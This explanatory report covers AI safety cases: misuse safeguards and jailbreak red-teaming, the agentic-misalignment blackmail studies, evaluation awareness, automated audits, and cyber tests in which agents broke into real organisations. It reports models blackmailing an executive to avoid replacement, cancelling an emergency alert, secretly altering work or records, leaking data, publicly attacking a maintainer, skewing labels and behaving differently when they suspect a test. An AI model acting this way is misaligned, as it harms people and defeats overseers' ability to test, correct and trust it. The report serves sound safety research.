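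OpenAI's standard in August, that it "cannot rule out" a Critical capability, worked as a trigger of this kind. It led OpenAI to tighten its controls further 25 days before confirming that Astra met the threshold, but that left little margin. OpenAI had already introduced strict controls on training and testing after the earlier break-in by its agents. Once the Astra results arrived, it had to strengthen them again and pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. That work had evidently been done under controls that OpenAI now considered too weak for such a model. With a lower trigger, the stronger controls could have been in place before they were needed.

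No trigger can help once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have a copy. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, and AISI has since found a smaller gap on some cyber tests. A developer who publishes weights has to choose a margin large enough to last as long as people use the model.

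## The misuse case that rests on safeguards

Once a developer can no longer say its model is too weak to help with an attack, it has to argue that safeguards will stop people from getting that help. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote out a full argument of this kind for an imaginary developer. They leave the type of harm open, but several steps assume a novice trying to make a pathogen. The danger of biological weapons is also behind some of Anthropic's main release decisions.

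Several staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) co-wrote the paper, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains their motivation. AISI was already testing safeguards extensively, but a developer also needs to know what to measure and how good the result must be before it releases a model.

The top claim is that the guarded model adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. Three other claims support it:

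- The model could exceed that amount only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- While the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own procedures, the added harm stays below the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is available.

### Measuring the effort

The imaginary developer has trained its model to refuse harmful requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and answer, and block the dangerous ones. The developer also verifies users' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and pays a bounty to people who report jailbreaks. It updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours to patch known jailbreaks.

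To test these safeguards, specialists write a set of requests that represents the help a novice would need. Real requests could give red-teamers dangerous information, so the developer may use safer proxies if it has trained the safeguards to refuse those just as thoroughly. The people who build the safeguards never see the set. A red team then tries to get the model to answer the requests, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unguarded model's answer.

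The result is a curve for each red-teamer that shows how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours. An attack success rate would be less useful, because building a weapon requires a long series of answers and the attacker cares about the total time.

Clymer and colleagues evaluate account bans separately. Red-teamers who were really banned would spend much of the test opening new accounts, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

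Testing safeguards separately can also reveal a weak one that a stronger one hides. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused one set of harmful requests. Variants with all their safeguards on always refused these requests, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

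### From effort to expected harm

An uplift model turns the red team's results into an estimate of harm. The simplest version uses four numbers, all invented here. Each year 200 people attempt an attack. Each has a 0.5% chance of success without the AI model and a 1.5% chance with an AI model that has no safeguards. Safeguards make 90% of them give up on the AI model and attempt the attack without it.

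| Situation | Calculation | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 × 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Model without safeguards | 200 × 1.5% | 3.0 |
| Model with safeguards | 180 × 0.5% + 20 × 1.5% | 1.2 |

The model adds 2.0 successes a year without safeguards and 0.2 with them. In general:

added successes = attempts × share who keep using the model × (chance with the model − chance without it)

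The developer multiplies this by the average harm per success and compares the result with its limit.

The 90% stands in for a more detailed calculation. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker's chance of success grows with the time invested, and that attackers differ in how much time they are willing to invest:

expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average harm per success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of the time that attackers will invest. The developer calculates this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the guarded model, then subtracts. The safeguards delay the attacker:

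p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In this formula, r is the number of answers the attacker has obtained, Q is the number of requests they make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r answers past the safeguards, taken from the red team's curves. Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers and makes two requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after 80 days, and many attackers will have given up by then.

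### The input that matters most

Suppose the developer's limit is 0.5 added successes per year. The table changes only the share of attackers who give up on the model:

| Share who give up | Expected successes per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The safety case depends more on the share of people who give up than on any other number. If that share fell from 90% to 80%, the added harm would double, just as it would if the number of attempts doubled. But the number of people who want to make a biological weapon probably changes slowly, while the share who give up can drop from 90% to almost zero in a day if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request. The added harm would then rise tenfold.

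Raising the assumed chance of success without the model from 0.5% to 1.0% increases the expected total from 1.2 to 2.1, but reduces the guarded model's contribution from 0.2 to 0.1. A developer that overestimates what novices can do on their own therefore makes its model look safer than it is.

Other companies' models are part of this baseline, because an attacker who gives up on one model can try another. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, so a price of $300 would deter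 very few novices. A safety case of this kind limits only the risk that one model adds. The total risk can still be high, and each badly guarded competitor makes the next developer's limit easier to meet.

### Watching for failure after release

Safeguards that hold on the day of release may fail later, since far more people can then look for a way past them. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case therefore keeps its red team working for as long as the model is available. The red team searches the internet for jailbreaks and can buy them with the same budget a novice would have. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

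Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, which makes the guarded model as helpful as the unguarded one. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because a novice needs a long time to carry out an attack even with full help.

The simple example is a harsher test because it assumes that every attacker benefits at once. If the bypass works for one month, the model adds 2.0 ÷ 12 = 0.17 successes in that month and 0.35 over the year, which is within the limit of 0.5. If it works for three months, the yearly figure is 0.65, which exceeds the limit. Neither calculation helps if a jailbreak would let someone cause mass harm within days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month response would then be too slow and leave the problem open.

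Bounties contribute to this monitoring because a valid claim reveals a vulnerability that the developer can patch. A period without claims is also evidence, but its value depends on how many skilled people tried and whether the reward was worth their time. The black-market price of a jailbreak is another useful signal. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to buy any jailbreak whose price falls below what a novice might conceivably pay.

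Outside tests show that a model's refusals can change after release. SecureBio has begun regularly running the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly flat results for October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. That change made the model more useful, but a model could start answering more harmful prompts just as suddenly.

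Developers can also look for real misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cases of biological misuse. Only one of the cases involved Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. This is mildly reassuring, but a count of detected cases doesn't show how many the company missed.

### Red-teamers, shared bypasses and expert guesses

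The calculation treats red-teamers as substitutes for real attackers. Clymer and colleagues defend this by making the red team stronger than a typical novice. The developer hires people who have broken safeguards before, pays them well for success, and gives them at least the information and resources a novice would have. The red-teamers hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. They cannot break the law, so experts have to estimate how much illegal methods would help.

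A red team that is better than the average novice can still miss what a much larger crowd would find. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public jailbreak contests. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people took part in the latest one, in November 2026, and 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke at least one model. The results of a small team of typical participants could therefore understate what the best can do. Skilled outsiders matter even if they mean no harm, because they may publish what they find.

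Publication breaks another assumption, that each attempt is independent. If there is a 10% chance that a public bypass works for a whole year, the expected number of successes rises from 1.2 to:

0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.38

The model's contribution nearly doubles, from 0.2 to 0.38. That average is also misleading, because the model adds 0.2 in most years and 2.0 in a bad year. Clymer and colleagues agree that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose numbers pessimistic enough to compensate. Their main reply to the shared bypass is the simulation and the one-month deadline. This is a good reply if the developer learns of the bypass promptly, but if a small group keeps it secret, the one-month deadline may start too late.

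Most of the other inputs come from experts, who have very little data on biological attacks by novices. They must estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how likely they are to succeed. Such judgements can differ widely. When Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Claude Mythos 5.1 helped with chemical weapons, two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches.

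Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but believe that an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also warn that if developers are pessimistic about every input, the calculation will keep raising false alarms. Turner (2026) discusses the related gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. Developers can sensibly use the uplift model to find out which estimates could reverse the decision. For example, a limit of 0.5 provides little assurance if two equally qualified experts would put the result on either side of it, at 0.2 and 2.0.

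### When the safeguards are not there

Clymer and colleagues give the least support to the claim that safeguards will stay in place. They offer the developer's procedures and a judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. They do not explicitly discuss stolen weights.

As with GPT-6 Astra, the classifiers and bans work only while the developer controls the model, and a thief could also train away its refusals. A novice is unlikely to be able to steal the model. The greater danger is that a skilled thief sells or publishes the files, which would raise the expected successes in the example from 1.2 to as many as 3.0. The one-month deadline would then be useless. A convincing safety case would need a separate argument about security, with its own red team.

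Safeguards can also be missing without any theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but in many cases the screening could not have stopped even a fairly unskilled attacker. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so monitoring could not reveal the problem.

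Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' messages. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The red-teaming transcripts are a rough positive control, since they show the search could detect this type of content, but not how much it missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. It also concluded that other such gaps are now more likely to exist, and raised its rating of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

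On the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without blocking classifiers. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The fast response supports the second claim in the safety case, but the two incidents are strong evidence that the third should not be assumed.

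### Anthropic's decisions from Opus 4 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic activated the stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not established this. The protections combined tighter security for the model's weights with classifiers aimed at chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks, paid outside firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of them, and exempted some manually vetted users from the classifiers. These measures closely resemble those in the example safety case from the same month.

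Anthropic began offering its more capable models in two forms, one with weaker safeguards for approved users and one with stronger safeguards for everyone else. The stronger safeguards hinder legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier detects a restricted biology task, it sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 5. In August 2026 the company loosened the system after too many harmless requests had triggered it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this cut blocks by about 85%, while risky work in areas such as virology and toxicology remained off limits. Removing those blocks need not weaken protection if nearly all of them were mistakes, but only a new round of red-teaming can show that.

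Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) attributes Fable's general release to its strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations that do biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos. The safety argument for Mythos relies more on vetting, so the key estimate is the chance that a dangerous person gets access through an approved organisation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

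The system card for the two models, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to produce a research report. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. Graders estimated that the reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

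Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, gives more detail on weapons. Biology experts who worked with a version without safeguards rated its uplift at a median of 2 out of 4, which indicates it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Users who knew how to challenge the model's advice were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. The need to catch these errors probably limits how much the model helps novices for now.

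Anthropic uses this evidence to decide which of its two capability thresholds a model has reached. At the lower threshold, a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached this level and relies on safeguards to keep the risk "low, but still not negligible". At the higher threshold, a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Mythos 5.2 had reached it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the judgement about Mythos 5.1 depends mostly on the model's failures in human red-teaming.

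The Next Web reports that Anthropic changed the wording of the higher threshold, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" with new weapons and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The company says its models may provide significant uplift but do not meet the new definition. Under the old wording, it might have had to treat them as above the threshold.

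### Gray Swan's figures

The exercises with Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 measure what the model can do, so they help estimate an attacker's chance of success with an unguarded model. They do not show how many attackers the safeguards would stop. Gray Swan measures something closer to this, the chance that one attempt at a jailbreak gets a model to help with biological weapons. It has tested 54 models with both single messages and longer conversations. The table gives its results for three models from November 2026, with the number of attempts that would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success if attempts were independent:

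| Model | Chance of a break per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 11 |

These rates could mean strong or weak protection, depending on what each break gives the attacker. If each break yields one answer and the attacker needs 40, they would have to make about 1,380 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, and a developer that bans suspicious accounts would have many chances to intervene. If one break reveals a method that works on every request, a few dozen attempts could be enough. The input to the uplift model is the time or money it takes to get the whole set of answers. FAR.AI's estimate of the cost of a reliable jailbreak is closer to that input, but it covers only four models from July 2026.

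## The blackmail scenario and whether models take tests for real

A safety case also has to cover harm that an AI system does without being asked. Evaluators usually study this by staging a situation in which the model could gain something by misbehaving. The result is useful only if a similar situation could arise in real use and the model would behave the same way there.

### The 2025 study and its successor

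The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The tested model handled email at a fictional company, and its goal was to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive was about to replace the model, and that this executive was hiding an affair. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how the researchers discouraged milder responses. For example, they told the model that the decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds. The researchers counted a response as blackmail only if another model judged it to be so and a text search found the right address and threatening words.

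All 16 models in the study attempted blackmail at least some of the time. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers removed the threats to the model and its goal, the harmful behaviour disappeared, with one exception. In a more extreme version, the model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most models cancelled the alert when they faced both replacement and a conflict with the executive's agenda.

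In another version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it described the situation as real and 6.5% of those where it described it as a test, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Opus 4 AI Blackmail Behavior Varies by Deployment Scenario* (2025).

These models are now old, and Anthropic has since reported large improvements on the original scenario. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore looked for new failures in newer models. They ran each of these three scenarios 20 times per model:

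| Situation | What counted as a failure | Highest rate | Models with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent objects to an experiment it has to run | Secretly changing the work | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | 10 of 12 |
| The user is hiding a payment from investors | Altering company records | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | 2 of 13 |
| The agent's company misreports a safety result | Sending confidential information outside | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | 6 of 13 |

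Even a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to 14%, by the same calculation as for the 520 prompts. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models, because they refined each scenario by testing it on a few of them and may have missed a version that would have made the others fail.

### The dispute over the scenario

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of this type of research. Its twelve authors, all of whom work at AISI, compare the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, which lost credibility after a researcher reviewed recordings and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting a chimpanzee called Nim. They do not deny that AI systems might scheme, but think many of the studies could not show it.

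To get from the blackmail study to a real danger, one has to accept four premises.

The version without threats is good evidence that the threat caused the blackmail. But Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies that give a model conflicting goals often sound alarming only because of the story around them. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one about which dessert to recommend.

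Summerfield and colleagues think a model that misbehaves in an elaborate fictional story could be playing a part, like an actor who plays a gangster without being a criminal. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it called the situation real than when it called it a test. This is some evidence against their explanation, because a model performing for its testers should have done the opposite. The evidence is weak because the researchers did not control what the model said about the situation, and whatever led it towards blackmail in a given run may also have led it to call the situation real.

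*A deployed agent could face a similar choice.* This is the weakest premise. The researchers wrote that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. Each element of the scenario is fairly ordinary, since companies give agents access to email and replace old models. The combination is much less likely, especially with no harmless option available.

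*It would happen often enough to matter.* The study provides no evidence for this and did not try to.

Defenders reply that a staged scenario is meant to show that a behaviour is possible, not how common it is. Summerfield and colleagues accept that single examples can reveal worst cases, but want researchers to check that the behaviour recurs. One instance can mislead, just as a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may have made an honest mistake. In the blackmail study the behaviour did recur within the scenario, where many models blackmailed in most runs. The study is therefore good evidence that models can blackmail, but almost no evidence of how often they would do so outside it.

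### Which claim a safety case needs

The difference between the two claims is clear if the expected number of incidents is written as a sum over situations, s:

expected incidents = N × Σₛ P(s) × P(harm | s)

The blackmail study found that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of trials of one scenario. It did not measure how often similar situations arise in real use. If an agent has 10 million sessions a year and one in a million resembles the scenario, a 96% rate would produce 9.6 blackmail attempts a year. If only one in a billion does, it would produce about one per century.

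A safety case for keeping harm below a limit needs an upper bound on this whole sum. Evidence that a model could misbehave cannot provide that bound, but it can be a defeater. If a developer argues that its model would never coerce anyone, one realistic counterexample refutes the argument. Such evidence is also enough to justify an oversight argument, which already assumes that the model might misbehave.

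The critics' point about frequency does not help the developer much, because the developer bears the burden of proof and cannot treat an unknown P(s) as zero.

### How evaluation awareness biases a test

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. *Deployment Awareness* describes both cases. A misaligned model that recognises a test may hide its misalignment, while a well-behaved model may treat the test as role-play, which reveals little about what it would really do. If a is the share of test runs in which the model takes the situation for a test, then:

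measured rate = a × r_test + (1 − a) × r_real

Here r_test is the failure rate when the model takes the situation for a test, and r_real is the rate when it takes it for real. With Claude Opus 4's rates of 6.5% and 55.1%, a model that recognised 80% of its tests would fail 16% of them overall, less than a third of its rate in situations it took for real. The error can also run the other way. A model that readily plays the villain in obvious fiction might fail 30% of the tests it recognises and 5% of those it takes for real. If it also recognised 80% of its tests, it would fail 25% overall, five times its rate in situations it took for real.

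Lynch and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.1 Pro do not fit the theory that models simply behave better when they suspect a test. Gemini suggested in 12 of 20 runs that the scenario might be a test, more often than any other model did. It secretly changed the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there are too few runs to establish a difference in either direction.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two main ways. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes unprompted awareness, when a model mentions a test in its reasoning or answer, from prompted awareness, when it can tell tests from real use if asked. Unprompted awareness gives a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and prompted awareness is probably closer to an upper bound. Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting transcripts is not the same as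 knowing that one is in a test, just as a program that sorts indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know where its own computer is.

How often a model classifies transcripts as tests when asked can differ greatly from how often it mentions testing in its reasoning. Williams and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a set of scheming scenarios. When asked, the model classified 99.99% of the transcripts as tests, but its reasoning had mentioned an alignment test in only 26.8% of them. In ordinary use, the figures were 5.4% and 0.018%. Williams and colleagues also measured "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model's behaviour will be checked or graded. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language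 Models* (2026) describes one case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

A more direct way to test whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour is to suppress that awareness inside the model. Lynch and colleagues report that this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. Altering a model's internal workings can have side effects, so 7% may not be its true rate, but the 0% is clearly unsafe to rely on. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a useful positive control for this method. The researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then showed that a similar change to its internal activity made it act as if people were really using it.

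Running more tests helps catch only some misaligned models. A model that recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves in the rest has about a 95% chance of misbehaving in at least one of 300 independent tests. A more cautious model might misbehave only when it is confident that the situation is real, so it could pass all 300 without recognising any of them as tests.

### Scenarios taken from real use

The simplest way to get realistic scenarios is to take them from what users do, but how they are selected matters. In the system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that error rates on its tests built from earlier models' failures do not represent average use. Such tests are useful for finding out whether a failure is possible, but not for estimating how often it happens.

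Replaying a random sample of past conversations with a new model, as Williams and colleagues did, comes much closer to measuring how often a behavior occurs and largely avoids evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5.

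For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate on average than a simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Replay was more accurate for only 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour. It did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 cases. Replay is therefore most useful for detecting changes from one model to the next. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service, which OpenAI expects to reduce.

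Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to outside services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the model were guessing.

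Outside auditors cannot use a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on a chatbot, but nobody has shown that the method works for agents.

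Replay would probably never have produced the blackmail scenario. It misses very rare behaviour, and the main study excluded business customers, who are the most likely to give an agent access to company email. The study also generated only one new response per conversation, while the harm from an agent may build up over many steps. Testers still have to invent scenarios to look for rare and severe failures.

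### Automated audits

Petri, a free testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of the work of inventing these scenarios. A person writes a short description of a situation. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates the tools over many turns, and a "judge" model scores the tested model's behavior. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made descriptions. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and such audits contribute to its risk estimates.

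Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced realism checks in January. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that version 3.0 followed in May, when Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Anthropic describes two additions. Bloom, previously a separate tool, examines one chosen behaviour in depth, while Petri searches more widely. Dish runs the test inside the software that surrounds the model in real use, with its real instructions and tools, so the auditor has less to invent.

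Researchers often measure an audit's realism by its "realism win rate", which is how often a model judges a transcript from the audit to be more realistic than one from real use. A perfect imitation would win 50% of the time. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to raise this rate by having the auditor draft several versions of each step. A copy of the model being tested then criticised the drafts and chose the most realistic.

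| Model being tested | Win rate, standard audit | Win rate, revised audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

In a separate set of coding scenarios, Dish alone raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but to no more than 3% for the other four models. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. All the audits in the table are still easy to tell from real use, and the gains may be partly an artefact, because the same model that chose the drafts also judged the final transcripts. A misaligned model could also deliberately give bad advice about realism.

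Other studies suggest which details matter for realism. When Anthropic gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code in five coding scenarios, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. More natural user messages helped little (*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*). Sometimes the task itself reveals that it is a test, since few real users would give a model both evidence of a crime and free use of an email account.

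Making the audits more realistic also changed which failures they found. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced much of GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the standard audits to drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The model took these steps when it found evidence of wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and could not reach anyone. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the realistic audits, more often going along with harmful requests that were part of routine work, and Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have taken actions it had not. These results support the critics of the blackmail study, since scenarios that close off every good option can produce dramatic failures while missing quieter and more likely ones.

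As the audits became more realistic, they strayed further from the situation the testers had asked for, especially with GPT-5.5. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing on longer audits with many branches, they found more bad behaviour, but in less realistic transcripts. Such audits are a sensible way to search for possible failures but a poor basis for estimating how often they occur.

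The judge can be wrong too. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when it was told that the correct one would be used to train such refusals away, but only 3.3% of the time when it was told that the training would instead penalise the other label. A stricter definition greatly reduced the errors. Developers should therefore have people check a sample of the labels, and avoid telling the judge how its verdict will be used.

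### Comparing tests with later incidents

Real incidents provide an independent check on whether a scenario was plausible. Lynch and colleagues cite one in which an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to an open-source software project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into reversing the decision.

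Here, as in the blackmail scenario, an agent tried to coerce a person who stood in its way. But there was no secret affair and no threat to replace the agent, which had plenty of harmless alternatives. The incident makes coercion by agents more plausible in general, but it doesn't make the 96% figure more relevant to real use. It also suggests a better scenario for the next test, in which an agent with permission to publish receives an ordinary refusal.

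Incidents are a poor guide to how often problems occur, because people notice and report only some of them, and nobody knows how many sessions went well. Developers can get a better estimate by taking the same measurements before and after release, as Williams and colleagues did. Staged tests can also cause incidents, as when agents in cyber tests reached real companies.

### A rule for weighing scenarios

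Testers can rank scenarios by plausibility, severity and what the test could reveal:

priority = times the situation arises per year × harm if the agent fails × chance that the result changes a decision

With invented figures for the shop's refund agent:

| Scenario | Times per year | Harm | Chance of changing a decision | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent confirms a refund it never paid | 10,000 | £20 | 30% | 60,000 |
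| Agent pays a refund nobody requested | 5,000 | £40 | 5% | 10,000 |
| Agent threatens a manager who plans to replace it | 0.01 | £1,000,000 | 50% | 5,000 |

The second scenario scores low on the last factor because the shop has already tested it thoroughly. A scenario that the model easily recognises as a test would also score low, because a clean result would persuade nobody.

The estimate of 0.01 for the threat is little more than a guess. If the true figure were 1, the scenario's priority would be 500,000, moving it from the bottom of the table to the top. When a severe scenario's priority depends this heavily on a guess, the shop should first check whether the situation can arise. If the refund agent cannot read staff email, it is unlikely to learn a manager's secrets, and the safety case can include that restriction in its scope. If it can read staff email, the 2025 study is reason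 enough to remove the access or have a person check its messages to staff, even though nobody knows how often an agent would make such a threat.

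## Cyber tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, some models mistook real organisations for part of a cyber test and attacked them, often while stating that everything around them was simulated. Evaluators worry about the reverse problem, that a model will recognise a staged scenario as a test.

The first case became public on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. It attacked the same company in four of those six runs, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

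All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges in environments built by the security company Irregular. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environment connected. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found the three incidents the next day. The earliest incident dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

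The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is a poor guide to future risk because one faulty environment exposes every run that uses it, so the runs are far from independent. The search had also missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. The known incidents served as a small positive control, but they all came from one partner's environments, so they show less about whether the search would find an incident that looked different.

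### Three responses to a real target

| Model | What it wrote about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Perhaps real, then simulated | Continued until the session ended |
| Internal research model | Simulated, then real | Stopped |

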